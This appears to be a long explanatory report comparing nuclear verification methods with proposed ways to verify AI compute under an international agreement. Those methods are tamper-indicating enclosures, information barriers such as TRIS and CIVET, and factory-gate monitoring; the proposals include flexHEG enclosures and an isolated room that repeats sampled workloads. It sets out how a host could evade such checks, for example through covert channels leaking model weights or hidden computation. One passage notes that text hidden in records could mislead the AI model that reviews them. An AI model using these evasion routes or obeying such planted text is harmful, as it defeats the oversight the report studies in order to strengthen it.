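3. With both connections in place, the resistor between the two junctions carries *I*/4 + *I*/4 = *I*/2. The voltage across it is *IR*/2, so the meter reads *R*/2.
4. Half the current was taking other routes, so those routes together also have resistance *R*. If someone cuts the resistor, only they remain, and the reading doubles to *R*.

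Real electrodes are much further apart than the threads, so a small hole changes the nearest readings by far less. In Oak Ridge's laboratory tests, electrode spacing affected how precisely the readings located damage. Damp fabric or a loose contact might also change a reading, and the laboratory was working on electrodes with added humidity and motion sensors. Cooper's *Potential Applications for a Conductive Fabric Seal* describes a prototype intended for a field trial at Savannah River.

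Optical fibres in a wall work similarly, since a cut stops the light. Pacific Northwest and Britain's AWE studied them for guarding warheads and monitoring equipment during dismantlement. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure* (2012) presents their fibre design and an acrylic one. Pacific Northwest revised the fibre enclosure after trying it in exercises. In *Fiber Optic Tamper Indicating Enclosure (TIE)* (2015), Anheier, Benz and colleagues call the revised enclosure robust and say it can protect equipment an inspector leaves in a host's facility.

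A sensor can also monitor the space inside a box. A light detector, for example, can monitor a container that should always be dark. Smartt and Gastelum warn that this works only if a breach changes what the sensor measures and the intruder cannot restore the earlier conditions without leaving a trace. Light and pressure sensors would suit a store of spare accelerators better than a running server, whose indicator lamps and fans would affect the readings.

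In *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures*, Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018) considered whether to add active monitoring to cabinets that show tampering only passively. Passive cabinets may be good enough inside an organisation's own buildings, but the IAEA leaves its equipment in buildings that belong to others. Active sensors can record when a breach happened and report it at once, but they need power, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has altered the log.

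### The enclosure proposed for AI accelerators

In *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) apply these ideas to AI. They propose attaching a small processor to each accelerator to check its work against agreed rules, and putting both in a "secure enclosure" so that the owner can't bypass the processor or read its secret keys. They leave open whether the enclosure should surround a chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or something bigger.

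The wall would contain a conductor in a winding pattern or a mesh, and the electronics would monitor its capacitance or resistance for changes. Alternatively, a radio signal inside the box could be used to detect a disturbance, although the cited prototype has been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors would check for lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and manipulation of the supply voltage. The sensors would be spread out so that an attacker could not disable them all at a single point.

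Banks and governments already protect cryptographic keys in special processors with tamper-sensing housings. Four such devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification scheme. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the housings work, which would be a problem under a treaty because the inspector has to authenticate the design.

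One version of the enclosure works without a battery. The electronics measure tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh and compute a secret key from them, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign its reports. But computing the key may take seconds, and a fast attack could be over by then. The key also has to pass along internal wires, where an attacker with the right probe might read it.

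### Evidence or disablement

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between an enclosure that records tampering and one that responds by disabling the accelerator. A record is enough to check claims about what a host has already computed, as long as inspectors can examine the enclosure and misuse doesn't have to be stopped at once. But it can't hold a host to a promise about the future, because a government that has decided to leave an agreement openly no longer cares if inspectors find broken enclosures.

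Researchers have considered three ways to disable an accelerator before an intruder gets control of it. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and could be added to existing hardware. Thousands or millions of tiny switches inside the chip could flip permanently and leave it inoperable, but the chip's designer would have to build them in. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn out critical parts.

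A false alarm costs the host far more if the enclosure disables the hardware than if it only keeps a record. Suppose that one server in 1,000 triggers its sensors by mistake each year. A data centre with 12,500 servers, each holding eight accelerators, would have 12 or 13 false alarms a year. Inspectors would have to examine those servers if the enclosures only kept a record, but if the enclosures disabled the hardware, the host would lose about 100 accelerators, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

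The host would also worry about deliberate false alarms, because a rival that found a way to set off the sensors remotely could destroy the host's AI hardware during a crisis. The host's certification would have to rule out remote triggering, which is much harder than certifying a box that only changes colour.

An intermediate option is for each accelerator to send a regular "all OK" signal, and for inspectors to investigate any that stop sending it. This does not damage the hardware, but crashes and network faults would also interrupt the signal.

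Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should aim for the kind of tamper evidence the IAEA relies on rather than absolute protection against tampering. That seems right for an agreement with regular inspections. States that want a guarantee against a sudden breakout would need disablement and would have to accept its risks.

### Fitting an enclosure to a running server

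Nuclear containers are mostly cold, silent and shut. An accelerator server is none of these, and heat is the first difficulty. A current Nvidia chip produces up to 1,200 watts, so eight of them produce 9.6 kilowatts, before counting the rest of the server. The flow of coolant needed to carry off a power *P* is

flow = *P* / (*ρc*Δ*T*)

where *ρ* is the coolant's density, *c* its heat capacity per kilogram and Δ*T* the rise in its temperature. If the coolant may warm by 10 °C, the server needs about 0.23 litres of water per second or about 800 litres of air. The water fits through two narrow pipes. The air needs large openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, while a radio sensor watches the foam's shape.

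Liquid cooling therefore makes enclosure easier, and some of the densest AI racks already depend on it. The pipes are still a way in, so the designer could fit them with a barrier that lets liquid through, or keep a closed loop of coolant inside and pass its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger in the enclosure wall. The second design leaves no open channel, but it adds parts that can fail inside a box that nobody is supposed to open.

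Putting the enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate would avoid the pipes, but the layer would have to conduct heat extremely well. Suppose it is a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, covering a chip face of 16 square centimetres. Moving 1,200 watts through it would take a temperature difference of about 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. A mesh embedded in ordinary plastic therefore could not be used there.

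Cables pose a different problem because they carry signals outside the enclosure. Pacific Northwest has tested a way to monitor the cable itself, intended for instruments that the IAEA leaves running unattended. Tedeschi, Smith and colleagues (2016) explain in *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems* that tamper-indicating conduit is impractical for these cables, which often run 100 metres or more. They sent a low-power signal down a 50-metre coaxial cable and looked for echoes. A disturbance in the cable reflects some of the signal, and the echo's delay shows where the disturbance is.

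In one series of tests, the team pushed a probe into the cable for two seconds at each of 13 points while the cable also carried pulses from a radiation detector. These pulses had interfered with the measurement until the team added a filter. The echo was about 8.5 times the largest background reading at 1 metre, but only about 1.9 times at 45 metres. A switch costing about $100 could let one instrument monitor eight cables in turn.

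The filter worked because the detector's pulses were mostly at lower frequencies than the probing signal. A server's copper network cables carry far faster signals, which would be harder to separate from the probing signal. An electrical echo test doesn't work on optical fibre at all. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting data before it leaves the enclosure, so that tapping the cable reveals nothing. The power supply can't be encrypted, which is one reason for the voltage sensors.

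Repairs may be the biggest practical obstacle. Assume again that one accelerator in 50 fails each year. About 15% of eight-accelerator servers would then have a failure in the first year, and 48% would have one within four years. Among racks of 72 accelerators, 77% would have a failure in the first year. Opening an enclosure requires an inspector each time, or at least a new enclosure and a new baseline record.

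Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the host needs and leaving failed ones in place so the enclosure can stay sealed. A rack of 72 that has to keep 64 working has about a 90% chance of lasting four years. The eight spares cost $240,000, but an open rack would need five or six replacements over that time anyway, so the extra cost is two or three accelerators, or roughly 3% of the rack's total. Failures of pumps, power supplies and memory would force some openings sooner. The method suits Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, which connect their chips through a central hub, better than Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one dead device disrupts the routes around it.

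Vibration has had less attention, and the tests of eddy currents, thermography and colour-changing plastic described above did not cover it. Fans and pumps run constantly, and a mesh that rubs or works loose could give the same reading as a cut mesh.

A server is easier to protect than a nuclear container only in that its enclosure does not need to last as long. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. An enclosure would therefore need to last several years, whereas one around nuclear waste might need to last decades. The building's power supply would run the sensors most of the time, and a battery would cover outages, transport and storage.

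### Chip, board, server or room

A larger enclosure has fewer openings per accelerator. Suppose that each board holds one accelerator and that an enclosure around it needs five openings, for two coolant pipes, a power cable, a network cable and a connector to the other accelerators. An enclosure around a server of eight accelerators might need 13, for two coolant pipes, two power cables, eight network cables and a management cable. For 100,000 accelerators, that makes 500,000 openings if each board is enclosed and 162,500 if each server is.

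Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a host would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from top leadership. The table applies the 1–2% range to the price of the accelerators alone. These figures are budgets rather than cost estimates, because nobody has built and priced such enclosures at scale.

| Enclosed unit | What has to cross the wall | Budget at 1–2% | Main drawback |
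|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | All its heat, and a dense array of electrical contacts | $300–600 | The chip's designer has to cooperate |
| One board | About 5 pipes, cables and connectors | $300–600 | The fastest links between accelerators are exposed |
| A server of eight | About 13 pipes and cables | $2,400–4,800 | One failure may mean opening the box, and one breach exposes eight accelerators |
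| A room of 100,000 | Doors, ducts, pipes, power, cables and people | $30–60 million | Technicians work inside the wall |

A chip-sized enclosure offers the strongest protection, since an attacker would probably need specialised tools such as a focused ion beam. Enclosing a whole room requires no change to the servers and could be ready soonest. Smartt and Gastelum describe coatings and thermography for checking the room's walls, and microwave or infrared sensors for detecting entry. But technicians go in every day, so the sensors would go off constantly. The walls would help to show that no accelerators had left the building, but would provide almost no evidence of whether those inside had been altered.

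Enclosing the whole server looks like the best compromise for checking what accelerators compute. If its eight accelerators are linked internally, their fastest connections stay inside the enclosure. On Nvidia's H100, those links carry about 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network, so there is much less data to encrypt. A case that fits a standard tray could also go around existing hardware, so there would be no need to wait for a new chip.

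### How soon, and against whom

Published estimates of readiness vary because they cover different designs and milestones. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. They estimate that enclosures and processors built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new hardware displaces the old.

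Ansari is less optimistic. In April 2026 he placed on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cites one estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years, and deployment another four years. He also cites an assessment that describes on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness".

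It seems realistic to develop an enclosure that only shows tampering within a few years. The laboratories have already tested meshes, scans and colour-changing materials separately, and the enclosure doesn't need a new chip. But those tests used plates, panels and fabric samples, so the combination still has to be shown to work around a hot server for years. The same timetable has much less support for an enclosure that disables the accelerator, because the enclosure must react within moments and almost never by mistake.

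Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The cost per device matters because a large violation requires many breaches. Using 3,000 accelerators would mean opening 375 of the 12,500 servers. If inspectors scan 296 servers at random and each scan has a 50% chance of spotting a repaired wall, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least one repair. If each scan has only a 10% chance of spotting a repair, the chance of finding at least one is 59%.

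The calculation assumes that each repair succeeds or fails independently of the others. A state that found a way to repair the wall perfectly could use it on all 375 servers, and scanning more of them wouldn't help.

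## Information barriers from warhead inspection, and the checking of AI workloads

Seals and enclosures can show that nobody has altered an accelerator, but not what it has computed. Checking that requires the inspector's equipment to process the host's models, code and data, which the host wants to keep secret. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem with radiation readings. To address it, the weapons laboratories developed the information barrier, which releases only an agreed result.

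### One measurement, from detector to lamp

In August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials an information barrier measuring a real weapon component at Los Alamos. MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues (2000), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*, describe the equipment. A measurement passes through it in four steps:

1. The operators put the closed container of plutonium in front of gamma-ray and neutron detectors.
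2. Cables carry the raw readings, which are secret, into a shielded cabinet, where analysers convert them into quantities such as the mass of plutonium.
3. A computer in the cabinet compares each quantity with an agreed threshold.
4. The yes-or-no results cross a data barrier to the display outside, which has only red and green lamps.

The system keeps data only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opens a cabinet door, a device called the security watchdog cuts the power to everything else. Restarting the computers overwrites their memory, so operators can do this before opening the door as an extra precaution. The watchdog consists of simple relays, with no chips or software, so an inspector can check it by tracing the wires. Most faults in it, such as a broken wire, cut the power.

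Inspectors also need to see the electronics working, so the designers added an open mode. About 20 seconds after a door opens, the power returns, but only if the detectors hold a specially modified container with a non-secret sample. That container presses only one of two switches, while an ordinary container, which might hold something secret, presses both and keeps the power off. The switches send no signal to the computers, so a program written to cheat couldn't use them to tell a test from a real measurement, though it might still recognise a familiar test sample from the readings.

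### Attributes

MacArthur (2002), in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, calls this method attribute verification. The readings are secret, but the thresholds they are compared with and the result of the comparison are not. The Los Alamos system tested six attributes.

| Attribute | Test |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Its characteristic gamma rays stand out clearly from the background |
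| It is weapon-grade | Less than 0.1 parts plutonium-240 to one part plutonium-239 |
| There is enough of it | More than 500 grams |
| It is old | It dates from before 1 January 1997 |
| It is metal, not oxide | Neutron and gamma-ray readings do not both show signs of oxygen |
| It is symmetrical | None of eight groups of neutron detectors differs from the average by more than 15% |

The Russian visitors first watched the system measure two non-secret samples with the doors open. One was a lopsided stack of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The operators then closed the doors and measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide for a repeat measurement with the doors closed, to check that the answers were consistent. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology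 Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the scientists showed, without releasing secret information, that the pit had the declared characteristics of weapon-grade plutonium.

The demonstration is good evidence that a barrier can protect the host, but weaker evidence that an inspector could trust one. The Russians could examine the equipment closely at the end, but the designers aimed only to persuade them that full authentication would be possible.

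Attribute tests are also fairly easy to pass. The mass threshold was 500 grams because the United States had already disclosed that every American pit containing plutonium has at least that much. A host whose pits contained more could keep some of the plutonium and still get a green lamp. A threshold closer to the true mass would catch this but reveal more about the design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list of attributes may itself be sensitive.

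### Templates

In template comparison, the equipment records a reading from an item that the inspector already accepts as genuine, then checks whether other items match it. This requires no thresholds for mass or age. A match shows that two items are alike without revealing how much plutonium either one contains. A match is also harder to fake, because a fake item has to reproduce the whole reading.

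Sandia had experience with templates from inside the American weapons complex. The Pantex plant in Texas has used one of its systems since 1994 to confirm the identity of stored pits. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe a version for use between rival states, known as TRIS. It sorts the gamma rays from an item into 17 energy bands and compares each band with the template by calculating, approximately,

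*χ*² = (1/17) × Σ (*x* − *t*)² / *σ*²

where *x* is the reading in a band, *t* is the template's value for that band and *σ* is the expected error. If the items are identical, random error alone gives a result of about 1. TRIS reports a match if the result is below 4, which means that the typical difference can be up to twice the expected error. The expected error includes an allowance for normal variation between items of the same type.

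TRIS has two computers in a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret readings, while the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data are present, the computers can exchange only numbered codes. If the red computer sends a 7, for example, the black one displays the fixed message its program lists under 7.

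The host supplies TRIS because Sandia's designers treat protecting the host's secrets as the more important requirement. The inspector gets several ways to check it:

- An eddy-current scan takes about ten minutes and identifies the case by its welds.
- The inspector types in a number, and each computer combines it with its own software to produce a short code. The code has to match the one from an identical unit with trusted software. If the number is new each time, the host can't store the right answer in advance.
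- Both sides contribute a random number to the key that signs the template, so neither can forge a template alone.

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* points out two remaining gaps in the design. The gamma-ray analyser was outside the protected case, and a logic chip inside the case held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia was still revising the system more than 20 years later. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with the two computers in separate enclosures and the circuit boards turned so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily.

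Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had built a simpler barrier earlier. Sastre (1988) proposed the concept in *CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology)*, and the laboratory made a prototype in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a single custom circuit board with an 80186 processor and no operating system. All its memory is on four removable cards, which hold the program, the inspector's security codes, the host's templates and temporary data. Before running each piece of the program, the board checks it against the inspector's card and stops if they don't match. The inspector sees only a "go" or "no-go". CIVET has checked warheads and their components in exercises for the Energy and Defense departments, according to *Building a dedicated information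 barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*.

Russian specialists who studied the design listed ways to attack such a system, such as memory chips disguised as capacitors, hidden transmitters, and a radiation source behind the wall to create false readings. Some of their remedies were simple, like measuring the voltage in a circuit after switching off the power to find a concealed battery.

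If the template comes from a fake warhead, every matching fake will pass, however much care goes into the electronics. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, call the trusted item a "golden copy" and suggest taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on.

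### The box that the inspector may not open

A dishonest host could build a barrier that works correctly in every test but shows green for a fake whenever it receives a secret signal. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues call this a hidden switch in Pacific Northwest's *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (2001). The signal could be a radio pulse or a tiny radioactive label on the container. Test measurements won't expose the switch, because the host has no reason to send the signal during a test. The inspector has to take the equipment apart, preferably in private. Geelhood and colleagues argue that if the inspector can't establish that the equipment is trustworthy, it would be much cheaper just to believe the host's declaration about the container.

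But once the equipment has measured a warhead, the host will not let the inspector take the equipment away. A component might still hold a trace of the secret reading, and the host can't be sure that cutting the power has erased everything. The inspector therefore can't examine the equipment they most want to examine.

The remedy is random selection among several copies, as long as the inspector chooses before any of them has measured anything secret. Suppose that there are *N* copies, that the host has altered *a* of them, and that the inspector picks one for use and *k* others to dismantle. The host gets away with it if the copy in use is altered and all the dismantled ones are clean. The probability of this is

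*P* = (*a*/*N*) × C(*N* − *a*, *k*) / C(*N* − 1, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. With ten copies, dismantling four limits the host's chance of success to about 11%, and dismantling all nine spares hardly improves on this. A host that alters only one copy still has a 10% chance that the inspector will pick it for use. In general, the chance never falls below 1/*N*, so reducing it to 1% would take 100 copies for one inspection. Repetition is cheaper. If the parties use ten new copies for each of three inspections, the host would have to be lucky all three times, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

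The calculation assumes that dismantling a copy always reveals an alteration. If the host knows of an alteration that the inspector can't find, the host can make it in all ten copies, and choosing copies at random doesn't help. Modern chips make this a serious possibility. Kowitt and colleagues note that a barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to show.

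### Simpler electronics, or none

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton have proposed using processors from the era of early home computers. These processors have much larger and simpler circuits than modern ones. Their age also helps because a manufacturer decades ago had no reason to hide a function for cheating in a future warhead inspection. Inspectors would still have to confirm that an old-looking chip was really old.

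Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest, have built an information barrier without a digital processor. They fire neutrons at an object and record when those that pass through reach a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time indicates a neutron's energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit counts neutrons only in agreed time windows, discards all other signals, and displays the count on a row of lamps. It has about 500 parts, only 15 of which handle the raw signal. Most of the parts are ordinary resistors, capacitors and transistors that an inspector can X-ray or test one by one.

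At Pacific Northwest, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine component, from plates of depleted uranium. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed. But the team did not authenticate the detector, its power supply or its cables, and did not work out how the parties would certify the system. Someone could also tamper with a transistor. Even so, the device would give inspectors a short list of visible parts to check.

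A neutron count reveals more than a yes-or-no answer, so the team also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil builds on what Engel and Danagoulian (2019) call physical encryption in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. If 6% of the neutrons at a certain energy get through both the foil and the warhead, the warhead might let through 30% and the foil 20%, or the warhead 60% and the foil 10%, and the inspector can't tell which. Equal counts still show that the reference and candidate warheads let through the same share, as long as the same foil is used for both.

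Glaser and two colleagues at Princeton published another approach in 2014, based on zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Nuclear Science*, in Princeton Alumni Weekly, explains that the host preloads each detector with a "negative" of the count it expects from a genuine warhead. If a warhead will add 3,000 neutrons at some position and the agreed total is 10,000, the host preloads 7,000. The inspector then sees 10,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead.

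Suppose the host wants to pass off a fake that lets through 4,000 neutrons. It prepares one detector with 6,000 for the fake and another with 7,000 for the reference warhead. But the inspector decides at random which detector goes with which item. Half the time the detectors are swapped, and the totals are 11,000 and 9,000 instead of 10,000 each. The host's chance of going undetected through ten such rounds is one in 1,024. Real counts also vary randomly, so the parties would need to agree on a margin of error.

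*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports successful experiments on key parts of the protocol. But the protocol needs at least one genuine reference warhead present at every measurement, whereas TRIS needs only a stored template. The inspector would have to know each time that nobody had swapped the reference. The host also takes a risk, because an error in the preload would show up in the total and reveal something about the warhead.

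Sandia has its own zero-knowledge method, CONFIDANTE. According to R&D World, it does not use the preloaded detectors and lets the inspector take the measurement in real time. In 2016, MIT researchers led by R. Scott Kemp announced another method, which uses a physical version of a cryptographic code to hide an object's shape and composition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes Kemp calling it the first "unspoofable" system. His claim was about the design in principle, and no treaty has yet used any of these methods.

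A 2023 Sandia project instead used commercial hardware and machine learning, because custom equipment takes a long time to develop. *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, describes software that identifies weapon-grade material from common gamma-ray detector data with over 90% accuracy. This approach would also make a barrier easier to adapt to an unfamiliar warhead. But an accuracy of 90% would mean ten wrong answers in every 100 inspections, and a false red lamp could cause a diplomatic crisis. A trained model on a commercial processor also looks harder to authenticate than a comparison of 17 numbers.

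### A barrier for AI workloads

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the idea to data centres and cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear work have produced no electronics that two rival states can both trust, except for extremely simple devices. The proposal therefore avoids relying on any chip that both sides have to trust.

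To record evidence of an AI workload, passive splitters copy the traffic on the network cables that connect a group of accelerators to the outside. The copy goes to a tap, a simple device that converts each chunk of traffic into a hash, a short code that would be different if any part of the chunk changed. The inspector receives only the hashes, which do not reveal the contents. The host keeps the traffic and can add a list of what each part was for. The host also gets a copy of everything the tap sends out and can recompute the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else.

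Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host must provide the original traffic, and the model and settings that produced it, to an isolated room inside the same data centre. If the host has changed the data, they no longer match the hash. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, which may take up only three racks. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each cluster repeats the computation, checks that it produces the recorded output and checks that the computation follows the agreement's rules.

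The clusters then compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless the results match. If they show no problems, the inspector might receive only the hashes that passed. If they do show a problem, the inspector could receive a message identifying the hashes of the suspicious data. Models, user data and code never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

This reverses the warhead arrangement, in which both sides have to trust a single box, TRIS, and the inspector therefore wants to take it apart. In Cankaya's room, the inspector can rely on a home-made computer, which the host doesn't have to trust as long as the host controls what comes out. The inspector therefore has less need to open a machine that has handled secrets. Both sides still have to inspect the enclosures, glass-fibre splitters and one-way optical links, but these contain no logic. The inspector's computer would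 presumably have to stay in the building afterwards or be shredded, because it might still contain part of a model.

Repeating an AI computation exactly is difficult because accelerators round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. The host would have to declare the type of hardware, the exact model weights, the software versions and how it divided the work among chips. It would also have to log the constantly changing number of queries that the chips processed together. Any remaining mismatch could look like cheating. Cankaya has used such details to reproduce the arithmetic for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but has not done so for one of the largest models.

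Random sampling limits the number of checks needed, as it does for seals. With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting violations that make up 0.1% of the work, however large the data centre is. The clusters must be able to identify violations in the work they check, which is easy for an unapproved model and difficult for a forbidden use of an approved one.

Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. The host would prove that it had done a computation correctly, without giving the data to any of the inspector's computers. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 108 proofs a day. In a fleet of 200,000 accelerators, 100 could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. A model 100 times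 larger would need about 1,000 accelerators for the same assurance. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found a practical way to reproduce an accelerator's rounding in them.

Nobody has built the complete system. Commercial network taps exist, but Cankaya knows of no product that hashes traffic at full speed in simple fixed circuits, as the design requires. The design aims to add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are goals, not estimates.

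### How much 1,000 answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so those answers could reveal at most one eight-billionth of it. At a million answers a day, copying the whole model would take almost 22,000 years.

That protects the weights but not small secrets. An encryption key may have only 256 bits, so 1,000 answers could carry three of them. Even a single answer about whether a model uses a certain technique might be valuable to a competitor. The host therefore needs to approve the questions as well as the format of the answers. In Cankaya's design, both parties can sign each checking program before it runs.

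Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues show in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* how a seemingly harmless answer can reveal a secret. In their hypothetical inspection, a genuine item contains caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to hide which. An information barrier reports "valid" if the radiation falls within a certain range. With a wide range, the answer can reveal nearly 0.8 bits of this one-bit secret.

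The figure is a worst case that depends on what the inspector already knows. If the inspector has learned from a spy that the container holds either the genuine cobalt item or a particular fake with yttrium, a "valid" result reveals that the item contains cobalt. A narrower range greatly reduced the leak here, but Reinhardt and colleagues caution that this would not always work. A perfect barrier is possible only if the answer is statistically unrelated to the secret, which is unlikely when both describe the same object.

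The 1,000-bit limit also applies only to the answers themselves. A malicious computer in the isolated room could send information in other ways:

- It could deliberately disagree with the other clusters so that no answer comes out. With three possible outcomes instead of two, 1,000 checks could carry up to 1,585 bits.
- It could vary the timing. If the inspector could distinguish 1,000 different moments at which an answer might arrive, each answer would carry almost 10 extra bits.
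- It could bypass the output cable. A hidden signal through the power supply at 1,000 bits per second would carry about 86 million bits in a day. At a million bits per second, the whole model would be gone in 93 days.

Cankaya proposes to limit the number of faults allowed before an investigation starts, and to have the host's equipment receive each answer and resend it at a fixed or random time. Shielding, filters and jamming would weaken signals that escape through the air or the power supply. The same concerns led Sandia to put a steel plate between two computers and connect them by light. The isolated room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre because the inspector's computer handles the host's most valuable secrets there. The room is also small enough to guard closely.

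### Where the warhead comparison fails

Templates carry over to AI better than attributes do. A regulator could test a model and add its hash to an approved list, and the clusters could then check whether the host was running exactly that model. This would be more precise than comparing gamma-ray measurements, and the regulator would know where the reference came from. But a warhead design can stay the same for decades, while companies frequently update their models and software, and every new version would need approval and a new hash. A model in training changes at every step, so no template can exist for it. The clusters would instead have to repeat a sample of the training steps and check that each one followed from the step before it.

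Thresholds for AI computation lack the physical basis that nuclear thresholds have. A plutonium weapon needs a certain amount of material of a certain quality, and the 500-gram threshold was at least based on real weapons. For AI, there is no known amount of computation above which a model becomes dangerous. A limit on training would have to be negotiated, and better methods could later produce the same capabilities with less computation. Cankaya also considers computation totals too coarse to show whether a host is following rules about how it uses its models.

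Checking rules about use requires judgement. An agreement might forbid fraud or secret propaganda campaigns, and the clusters would need another AI model to read the sampled records and recognise such uses. Someone could hide text in the records to mislead that model, whereas a gamma-ray detector inspecting a warhead can't be misled in this way. The parties would also need a way to decide whether a failed check was due to a violation, a software error or a misjudgement, since treating every error as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

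The most serious limitation is that a barrier examines only what the host presents to it. This is also true of warheads, but inspectors might find an undeclared warhead, while an undeclared computation may leave no trace if it never crosses a monitored cable. A host could send instructions to the accelerators through the power supply or by radio, let them work for weeks and retrieve a small result the same way. Cankaya would try to keep such signals below a few thousand bits per second and compare the accelerators' declared work with their capacity. Inspectors could also order the host to fill a machine's memory with random data and then test samples of it, which would show that the memory had no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for a typical group of accelerators, or hours if it included the disks.

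All of these checks start from a known group of accelerators, so, like seals, they can't help with an undeclared site.

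## Tracking warheads through dismantlement, and AI chips from factory to data centre

An inspector can check whether a host has declared everything by following items from the factory that makes them. The United States began doing this in July 1988 outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet inspectors went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, and the Americans went to Votkinsk. The Americans had the harder job because the Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had very similar dimensions (DeLand 2015, *Nuclear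 Arms Control at Sandia*).

Sandia had started work before the treaty existed. In 1986 the Pentagon urgently asked for a full-scale demonstration of how to monitor a missile plant, and the laboratory built one in Albuquerque in three months. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) explains why the system looked for missile parts. Warheads are too small to identify easily, so the designers chose something that would be difficult to hide, such as a rocket motor 2 metres across, 9 metres long and weighing up to 30 tonnes. The demonstration worked as follows:

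1. A fence leaves only a few exits for vehicles.
2. At the screening gate, infrared beams measure each vehicle's profile and a scale in the road weighs it. If it is too small or too light to carry a rocket motor, a traffic light turns green and the driver goes through without stopping.
3. Larger loads go to an inspection gate, where inspectors compare them with the host's declaration. If a railcar has room for three motors at most and the host declares three, the inspectors count three and look no further.
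4. If a large vehicle leaves without stopping, that is a violation in itself, and a camera records it.

The treaty allowed a simpler version, with foot patrols instead of a fence full of sensors, and no data sent off the site. DeLand recalls great scepticism that anyone would use the system. Sandia nevertheless developed the hardware for Votkinsk, including modular buildings, computers and sensors.

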